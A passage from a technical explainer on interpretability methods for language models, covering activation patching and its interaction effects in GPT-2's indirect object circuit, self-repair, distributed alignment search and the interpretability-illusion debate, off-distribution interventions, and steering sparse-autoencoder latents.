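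Standard tests of patching methods could easily have missed this. Researchers often test a method on networks where the correct answer is known, built with Tracr, which compiles human-written programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs. Noising and denoising agree perfectly on those networks, so a method that ignores interaction can pass the test and still fail on a trained language model.

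These are the results for five of the heads, averaged over 1,000 pairs of sentences. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
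| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Patching the clean output of L9H9 into a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than patching any other head. But replacing the same output in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, so the head's effect is almost nine tenths smaller when the rest of the network is in its clean state. Two researchers could both measure correctly and still disagree about whether L9H9 is the most important head in the model or a minor one. L9H6 ranks second by denoising, yet replacing its output in a clean run improves the model's answer.

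L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. This head helps detect the repeated name, but that information is useless in a corrupted run because the sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the later heads to copy. Denoising therefore assigns it almost no importance, while noising ranks it second.

### Removing more heads can do less damage

Interactions also occur between groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 circuit heads with their outputs on the corrupted sentence, and the logit difference fell by 4.75 on average. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68 on average. The larger replacement reduced the logit difference less in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

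Information about the names can reach the end of the sentence only through attention heads, so replacing every head makes the model give the same answer as on the corrupted sentence. The second number, 3.68, is therefore the total change in logit difference between the two inputs. Since the logit difference starts at about 3.6, this change leaves the model with almost no preference between "Mary" and "John". Replacing only the circuit takes the logit difference to roughly −1.2, so the model prefers the wrong name.

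The other 118 heads are responsible. While the circuit is intact they help, and replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone they push towards the wrong name, and replacing them raises it by 1.08. The change of 2.52 between these two effects is called a cross-interaction, and it makes the totals agree (apart from rounding):

$$3.68 \approx 4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52$$

It would be wrong to call those 118 heads helpful or harmful in general, or to treat the 26 as a self-contained unit.

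### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers encountered interactions years before anyone described them this way. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads were now copying the name, and Wang and colleagues labeled eight of them backup name movers. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages robustness to damage.

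*The Hydra Effect* found that knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of what the model had lost. *The Hydra Effect* called the result surprising because layers are never knocked out in normal use, so the spare capacity seems to waste parameters.

This behavior is now called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct word's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

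The effect of one component may always depend on the state of the others, and ablation may only reveal this. This is a simpler explanation than the one the name suggests, which is that the network detects damage and responds to it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tests the simpler explanation on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much later neurons and directions contributed to the correct verdict.

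If a later unit switched on only in response to damage, its contribution would stay level and then rise. For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution followed a sloping straight line instead:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

The slope γ was negative for 52 of these units. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights because their support for the verdict falls as the core's signal gets stronger. Weakening the core reduces this opposing influence, which looks like repair. The team fitted the lines at three values of λ and tested them at two values in between, where the typical error was 9% of a unit's range. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

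This is good evidence against a special repair mechanism in these cases, but it covers few cases. The four larger models did only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights visibly promote or suppress words related to truth.

It is also not possible to tell from interaction scores which heads back each other up. Wang and colleagues had described four of the eight backup heads as behaving like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these four have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, even though all four have negative INT, as one would expect if they duplicated the name movers' work. L10H2 is a better example of a backup. Its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed, yet its INT is only −0.07. INT measures how a head interacts with the rest of the network as a whole, so finding a head's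 partners still requires removing heads in combination.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Using only denoising to avoid the interaction removes eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads from the top 26, although the name movers depend on them. A more similar corrupted sentence doesn't solve the problem either. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced only the names and kept the repetition, INT almost vanished and the two rankings nearly matched. But noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, because both sentences contained a repeated name and those heads had no difference to transmit. Testing every combination of heads would account for all the interactions, but even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

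Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report interaction as a useful measurement in its own right. They take this view from epidemiology, where Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue for it using two simplified diseases in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Acid reflux causes cancer through interaction, because it inflames the esophagus and the inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues. Radiation causes infertility through pure mediation, because it permanently damages the gonads and the damage causes infertility even if the exposure has stopped. The distinction matters to a doctor because removing the cause still helps a patient with reflux, but is too late once radiation has damaged the gonads.

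In the indirect object circuit, the scores largely match what the heads do. Most of the name movers and similar backup heads have a high PIE and a negative INT. The heads that detect repetition have a PIE near zero and a positive INT, and the negative name movers have a negative PIE. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check these patterns only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles, partly by knocking out whole groups of heads. A positive INT can also have different causes. The repetition detectors and the negative name movers both have one, but removing an S-inhibition head makes the repetition detectors less helpful and the negative name movers less harmful.

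The approach is more persuasive when it reveals something new. Another circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier researchers had described its first few MLP layers as mostly a chain, in which each layer relies on the ones before it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP1 lowered the model's score by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, which suggests that the two layers have partly overlapping functions and that each compensates when only the other is ablated. Noising them one at a time would therefore understate their combined importance.

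### What a patching result supports

A noising experiment shows how a network's output on a clean input changes when one component's value is replaced with its value on another input. No unlabeled feature can make this result wrong, because the patch replaces the component's whole value.

Calling the component "important" is a broader claim, which the result might not support on other sentences or with other components in a different state. Even within one template-based task, effects vary a great deal. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across sentence pairs was larger than its average. With 1,000 pairs the average is precise, but it poorly predicts the effect on any single sentence. Reporting both the NIE and the PIE would at least show how much the result depends on the rest of the network.

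As in the refusal example, the experiment also doesn't show which of the transferred features caused the result. Features the two inputs share, such as being in English, stay roughly the same, so their own effects don't show up. They may still modify the effects of other features.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem with the S-inhibition heads, whose output carries both the repeated name and its position. Patching whole heads from pABC sentences changes both at once. To separate them, the researchers wrote sentences that changed only the name or only the position, and found that position mattered more. Together, the two signals accounted for the full average difference in the name movers' attention, so a third signal is unlikely to have played a large part there. But the researchers could run this check only because they already suspected both signals. Otherwise, to isolate one signal,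 they would have had to find the direction that carries it and replace only that part of a head's output.

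## Patching a learned direction

Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. Let $h_b$ be the activation on the base input, where the researcher makes the change, and $h_s$ the activation on the source input, which supplies the new value. Patching along one direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

The new activation matches the source along $v$ and the base along every direction perpendicular to $v$.

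Overlap can make such a patch misleading even when the direction is correct. In the toy network, patching from a holiday letter into a recipe along December's own direction copies a reading of 1.6, of which 0.6 comes from Christmas. The output rises from 0 to 0.36, although adding December to a recipe has no effect. In a language model, the researcher also has to find the direction first.

### How distributed alignment search works

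*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction from the effect of the patch. DAS starts from a high-level causal model, which is a guess at the steps the network takes. This model predicts what the output should be if one step took its value from the source input. DAS patches between many pairs of inputs and adjusts the direction by gradient descent so that the outputs match these predictions. The network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the prediction.

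One of their examples is a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

$$h_1 = 0.94 x_1 - 0.34 x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.34 x_1 + 0.94 x_2$$

The network answers yes if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Giving $x_1$ its source value should change the answer from no to yes. Copying the neuron $h_1$ from the source raises the sum only to 1.54, so the answer is still no. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which carries $x_1$, raises the sum to 1.88, so the answer correctly changes to yes. A search over single neurons would not have found this direction because it involves both neurons.

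One network was trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces for the two equality comparisons with an IIA of 100%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn how many directions a variable needs, and *RAVEL* (2024) reduced the computation by learning only those directions instead of a full rotation. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) first patches whole activations to choose a token position, then runs DAS there to look for a small subspace that encodes whether a phrase is metaphorical.

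The training objective rewards only the effect of the patch. It doesn't require the network to use the direction when nobody is patching it.

### A working direction built from two useless ones

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a patch can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. The paper combines two perpendicular unit vectors, a disconnected direction $u$ and a dormant direction $r$. Activations vary with the input along $u$, but changes along $u$ don't affect later parts of the network. Changes along $r$ would affect them, but activations don't vary along $r$, so neither direction can carry information from input to output.

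Now let $v = (u + r)/\sqrt{2}$. If the source and base differ by δ along $u$, they differ by $\delta/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{\delta}{2}\,u + \frac{\delta}{2}\,r$$

The patch is a compound intervention that changes the activation along both $u$ and $r$, but later layers respond only to the change along $r$. It uses variation along $u$ to move the activation along $r$, even though the component along $r$ was constant across the inputs.

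Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number. It turns $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input. When the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the base activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the third neuron, which normally carries the number, still holds 1.

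Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. Their pairs of sentences differed only in the order of the first two names, and they aimed to make the model answer with the repeated name, which is wrong. DAS found one direction in the MLP neurons of block 8 and another in the residual stream just after that block. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions are disconnected. They split the MLP direction into the part that the layer's output weights can read and the part they can't. They split the residual stream direction by what the name mover heads could read.

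| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unreadable part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of 100% would remove the model's preference for the correct name. Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of this preference, but patching the whole layer, which contains that direction, slightly strengthens it. Removing the unreadable part of each direction eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream direction faithful to the model's computation.

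The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two subspaces whose effects cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. The copying network can be interpreted the same way, since patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers its output by 4, which offsets the rise of 4 from the other patch. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely in GPT-2. They argue that almost any MLP layer between two parts that communicate through the residual stream will contain a direction like the patched one, and it would be strange if all those layers held canceling copies of the signal. They also replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that a successful patch reveals little about what the layer learned.

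### What the reply establishes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, a team that included the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so a faithful direction may well include a component that has no effect on those layers.

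Wu and colleagues tried to prove this with the copying network. Makelov and colleagues treat the network's third neuron, direction (0, 0, 1), as faithful. The readable part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction would fail the test for an illusion.

This calculation leaves the readable part at its original length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' test patches along the subspace that this part spans, so it rescales the part to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it restores the output to 5, and the faithful direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because this network has only one readable direction and both share it. The test therefore can't distinguish them here. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating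 the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles, so the example shows that the effect is possible but not which direction is real.

Wu and colleagues' reply criticizes the GPT-2 evidence because patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in logit difference can look large when behavior hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. But GPT-2's typical logit difference on this task corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name. A fall of 46.7% would reduce these odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial change for one component even if the answer stays the same.

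Their objection to another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also reported illusory directions that made the larger GPT-2 XL change facts, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only produce one particular answer, so this experiment adds little evidence about how the model stores facts. The indirect object experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

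The two teams largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They would consider a well-supported case of the effect interesting evidence of latent causal structure. That is reasonable if the question is what an intervention can make the network do. For a claim about how the network normally handles name position, the result for the whole MLP layer matters more, and Wu and colleagues don't show in their reply why it should be discounted.

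### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

The residual stream direction raises a further puzzle, because it also had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, measured halfway between them. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

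$$e(d) = (d \cdot \Delta)(d \cdot w)$$

and the effects along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to $\Delta \cdot w$, the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts have a negative total effect.

In their two-dimensional example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the input changes the activation. The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, about (0.92, 0.38). Patching along it moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and has an effect of 1.207. The input never changes the second coordinate, so the 0.354 comes from the patch. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the activation by (0.146, −0.354), which cancels the change in the second coordinate. This patch has an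 effect of −0.207, and the two effects sum to 1.

If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect, but the direction halfway between Δ and $w$ still has an effect of 0.5. This has the form of Makelov and colleagues' illusion, with Δ as the disconnected direction and $w$ as the dormant one. Between these extremes, if θ is the angle between Δ and $w$, the largest possible effect of one direction, divided by the effect of the whole, is

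$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This ratio is 1.207 at 45° and about 3.3 at 79.7°, the median angle in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks with two possible answers.

An unlabeled feature could also produce an excess. Suppose the source input changes two features, one raising the output by 1.2 and the other lowering it by 0.2. A patch that isolated the first feature would correctly have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for this in subject-verb agreement tasks, where the original pairs changed both the noun and its number, as in "senators" and "minister". They made new pairs that changed only the number. DAS still exceeded whole-state patching in all 84 combinations of model and task, by similar amounts. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. These results rule out the noun as the cause, but not some other unlabeled property of plural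 words.

### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran their main experiment on 90 tasks and 14 models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the readout, the last activation before the output. Everything that affects the answer passes through it, so patching all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. This is the total effect, *T*.

They trained DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives. The standard objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a larger effect until the model is almost certain of the source answer. Directions trained this way exceeded *T* in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, with a median effect between 1.64*T* and 3.00*T* depending on the model. Directions trained with an alternative objective, which penalized the squared distance from *T*, had effects a median of only 3.0% away from *T*,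 so most of the excess came from the cross-entropy objective.

Earlier in the network, a single activation usually carries only part of the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz compared each direction with whole-state patching at the same place. In the six smallest models, standard DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places (each a part of the sentence at one layer). In a review containing "I cherished it", for example, patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B has an effect of 0.09*T*, while patching the DAS direction has an effect of 0.86*T*. Most of the difference arises because patching the direction makes the last word attend more to the verb. When they held all later attention patterns at their values in the base run, the effect of the direction fell to 0.09*T*.

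Training the direction with *T* as the target of the squared error still produced an excess at these places, because they don't normally carry that much of the effect. Changing the target to the effect of patching the whole activation removed most of the excess. This identifies the objective as the cause, but it doesn't show that the new direction is the right one, because training forced its effect to have the right size.

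The same problem affects published comparisons. The CausalGym benchmark ranks methods for locating features on 29 grammatical tasks, and DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-activation patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. Tanyel and Ayvaz also rebuilt the results for six models and patched the whole activation at the places where DAS scored best. Essentially all of DAS's lead came from exceeding the effect of whole-activation patching at those places, rather than from finding better ones. DAS ranks high mostly because its objective rewards large effects. Some of the benchmark's conclusions hold up, including the route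 it describes for words such as "ever" that depend on an earlier "no".

They propose a check for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence.
2. Divide the learned effect by the larger of these. Attribute any excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
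3. If the whole activation has no clear positive effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The check takes at most five patched runs for each pair of inputs and needs no feature labels. It can miss effects that depend on three or more parts of the sentence together. They tested only single directions inside the network.

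In the GPT-2 results, the MLP direction clearly fails the check, because the whole layer has an effect of −8%. The residual stream direction has 1.14 times the effect of the whole stream, which is no reason to reject it but doesn't strengthen the evidence for it either. In the copying network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. It would pass, because the check only tests whether an effect is too large and not whether the network normally produces it in the same way.

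### Activations that no input produces

A patch can have a normal-sized effect through an abnormal mechanism, because mixing two activations can create one that the network never computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found that DAS, SAE reconstructions, and patches that add the average difference between two classes produce activations that diverge from the natural ones.

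Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim under study. For example, the patch may change an activation only along directions that don't affect later layers, or later layers may respond only to whether a value is positive, so that an unusual combination of values with the right signs has its normal effect. A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Whether a divergence is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim, because a patch that works through a hidden pathway still shows that the output can change, but not how the network normally changes it.

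They construct a network with two classes, A and B, in which one neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4)$$

The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The neuron outputs zero on all four. Adding the mean A activation minus the mean B activation, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The neuron now outputs 0.5, and that output alone makes the network answer A.

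This direction wasn't trained, so DAS and its objective didn't cause the fault. Comparing effect sizes would also miss it. The patched B activations give scores of 0.5 and 0.25, and the natural A activations give 0.25 and 0.5.

Hidden pathways can also make a patch's effect depend on context. In an extended version of the network, the patched activation produces the intended answer until a separate context value passes 0.75, when the network switches to a third class. Without the patch, the network doesn't switch until the value reaches 1. If the analyst hasn't labeled the context feature, it is a hidden effect modifier, and tests in ordinary contexts may not reveal it.

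One remedy is to train the patch to produce more natural activations. Grant and colleagues average real activations that have the feature values intended for the patched activation, then penalize the patched activation's distance from that average. They call this penalty the counterfactual latent loss. In a language model based on Llama, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, replacing the usual objective with this loss cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions transferred better to classes outside the training data.

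The method reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that it eliminates hidden pathways. Unlabeled features are also a problem, because the analyst can select real activations only by the features in the high-level model. The average therefore mixes whatever values the unlabeled features have.

### Testing what happens after the patch

Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their interventions move activations and to test those interventions in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, does both. Its interventions moved activations by 1.5–3.6% of their length in an early layer and 5.3–14.3% in a late one. But an experiment in Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) suggests that a small displacement provides little reassurance.

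Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and switching them off showed exactly which patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successful patches that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others did, so distance from natural activations was worse than guessing at identifying them. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the altered models. For the kinds of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on this task got most of their effect from the planted pathways.

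A test of the later layers was more successful. After a patch, it forces each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has on natural inputs that produce the same answer. If the patch's effect then disappears, that effect probably depended on abnormal activity. The test worked well for pathways that drove single neurons out of range, with AUROC scores from 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

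In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on out-of-range neurons. The figure was about 30% for one group of subject–verb agreement patches in Qwen2.5-7B, after Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Hidden pathways of this kind therefore seem rare in ordinary use. This is consistent with the oversized effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz frequently found, because a patch can produce them by changing attention while the neurons stay within their normal ranges.

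### What supports a claim about a direction

As with patching whole components, unlabeled features can't make the measured effect of a subspace patch wrong for the inputs tested. But the claim that the network uses the patched direction needs further evidence.

Makelov and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads write to their learned residual stream direction, as the known circuit predicts. They also found that this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. These results connect the learned direction to the heads before and after it, so they are much stronger evidence than a high IIA. But they relied on an existing account of the circuit, which researchers don't have for most behaviors.

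A direction that the network uses may still carry an unlabeled feature along with the named one. Suppose an analyst runs DAS for December on the toy network, using pairs of one recipe and one holiday letter. Patching the best direction raises the output from 0 to 1.09, while patching the whole activation raises it to 1.0. The analyst can see the small excess from this comparison, but not that adding December to a recipe has no effect.

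Pairs of texts that differ only in whether they mention December would expose that mistake. If both texts mention Christmas, the true effect of December is 0.6, but the best direction still has an effect of 0.8, because it again lies between the change in the activation and the direction that the output depends on. An analyst therefore needs controlled pairs to deal with the features they already suspect, and whole-state patching to expose an inflated effect without having to identify any features.

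## Editing single dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions in advance, so an analyst can edit a labeled latent without training a new direction for each claim. Steering with latent *j* changes the activation $h$ to $h + \varepsilon d_j$. Ablating the latent subtracts its current contribution, giving $h - z_j d_j$. If the analyst keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, either edit changes the activation by exactly the intended vector. The harder tasks are choosing the right latent, which researchers usually do from correlations, and finding out what else the edit changes.

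### What correlations leave open

Guo and colleagues define the quantity an analyst would want to know before making an edit. They call it the attribution, and it is the edit's average effect to first order:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)]$$

Here *H* is the activation, *F* is the output (in their experiments, the log-probability of the correct answer), Δ is the edit, and ∇*F* is the gradient. Statistics computed only from observed activations and outputs don't in general determine such an effect, and the toy network is an example.

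The sample contains recipes, with activation (0, 0) and output 0, and holiday letters, with activation (1.6, 0.8) and output 1.0. Adding the term $c(h_1 - 2h_2)$ to the formula for the output doesn't change the output on any text in the sample, whatever the value of *c*, because the term is zero for both activations. But adding December's direction, (1, 0), to an activation then changes the output by an extra *c*. The effect of this edit could therefore be any number, even though the correlations are identical for every value of *c*.

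That sample varies along a single direction, and real samples can be nearly as limited. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the activations in a group varied along at most ten directions out of thousands. Almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A larger sample would cover more directions, but a probe could still predict the wrong effect.

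### Three reasons a probe mispredicts an edit

To turn a correlation into a prediction, an analyst can fit a linear probe that predicts the output from the latent's reading, then multiply its slope by the average size of the edit. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, ρ, and prove that its gap from the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

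The omitted-variable term matters most for unlabeled features. Suppose the activation is $H = (X, X)$, so its two entries are always equal, and the output is the second entry. In the data, the output rises by 1 whenever the first entry does, so a probe that reads the first entry predicts that adding 1 to it will raise the output by 1. But this edit leaves the second entry unchanged, so it has no effect on the output.

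The Stein residual measures the gap between the slope across prompts and the network's average local sensitivity, which can differ when the output is a curved function of the activation. The edit–gradient covariance is zero for steering, because steering makes the same edit on every prompt. It can be nonzero for ablation, which removes more where the latent is more active, since the network may also be more sensitive there. Multiplying the average edit by an average slope leaves out this covariance.

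Guo and colleagues give an example of each term by itself. The last column of this table adds the result of carrying out the edit in full.

| Source of the gap | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | Gradient predicts | Full edit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted variable | $(X, X)$ | Second entry | Add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
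| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Subtract the activation | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe happens to predict the effect of the full ablation correctly, while the gradient is off by a factor of two. The identity explains why a probe misses the first-order effect, but the effect an analyst observes may differ from it.

In the toy network, the omitted-variable term and the Stein residual can both be nonzero. Suppose half the texts are recipes and half are letters. The December reading goes from 0 to 1.6 while the output goes from 0 to 1.0, so the probe implies that adding one unit of December raises the output by 0.625. The average gradient is only 0.3, since it is 0 for recipes and 0.6 for letters. The omitted-variable term accounts for 0.2 of the 0.325 gap, because each unit of the first entry comes with half a unit of the second in this sample,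 and the output's average sensitivity to the second entry is 0.4. The Stein residual accounts for the other 0.125.

The second entry is nonzero only because of Christmas, so the 0.2 measures how much an unlabeled feature skewed the probe. The analyst can calculate this value from activations and gradients without knowing that Christmas is involved.

### How far off the probes were

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one dictionary at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capital cities, finding antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others.

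For latents chosen by an observational test of importance, the median attribution was 2.8–4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model, so the probes typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of more than 20. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were both large, with medians of about 40–90% of the coefficient. The overstatement was worse for the latents with the largest coefficients, where small steering edits had less than 1% of the effect the coefficients implied. The gradient predicted the effects of these edits almost perfectly.

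The probes' success rate at predicting the sign of an ablation's effect, given earlier as 17–35%, can fall below chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probes read only the last token, where many latents never fire. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted a negligible effect for about a third of the selected latents even though the attribution was not negligible. Averaging the readings over all tokens fixed most of these misses, but the probes still overstated the effects overall.

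Gradients were also better for choosing which latent to edit. The researchers looked for the latent with the largest effect when steered at its highest observed activation. Across 28 comparisons, the gradient ranked that latent first 16 times, the importance test three times and the probe coefficient once. The advantage was less consistent for sets of up to ten latents. Ablating sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by the importance test in three of the four models, but smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B.

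### Where gradients stop working

A gradient is the slope at the starting point, so it doesn't reflect changes in slope further along. When the input is a recipe, the toy network's ReLU is off, so the gradient predicts that adding the Christmas feature will have no effect. But adding one unit of the feature raises the output from 0 to 0.4.

The same limit appeared in the language models. When Guo and colleagues steered at each latent's maximum observed activation, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect for nearly every latent. At five times that strength, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. Researchers often steer this strongly, and at that strength they have to run the edit to learn its effect.

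Even an accurate prediction does not establish that a latent is the mechanism behind a behavior. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a latent is necessary, sufficient or the only cause. Steering requires additional caution because the gradient measures how the output would respond if activations varied along a direction, so it can be large even when that direction is dormant. Ablation avoids this problem because a latent that is never active contributes nothing to subtract.

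### An upper limit on interference

A gradient for one output also doesn't reveal what else an edit changes. Miller and colleagues approach this through the overlap between directions. Their theory imagines raising one feature by δ and compares two outputs. One is the output if nothing but that feature had changed. The other comes from a model that reads every feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, so it also picks up the overlaps. Averaged over features, the expected squared difference between the two sets of output probabilities is at most

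$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A\rVert^2 \left( \mathbb{E}\lVert (G - I)Z \rVert^2 + \delta^2 (N-1)\mu \right)$$

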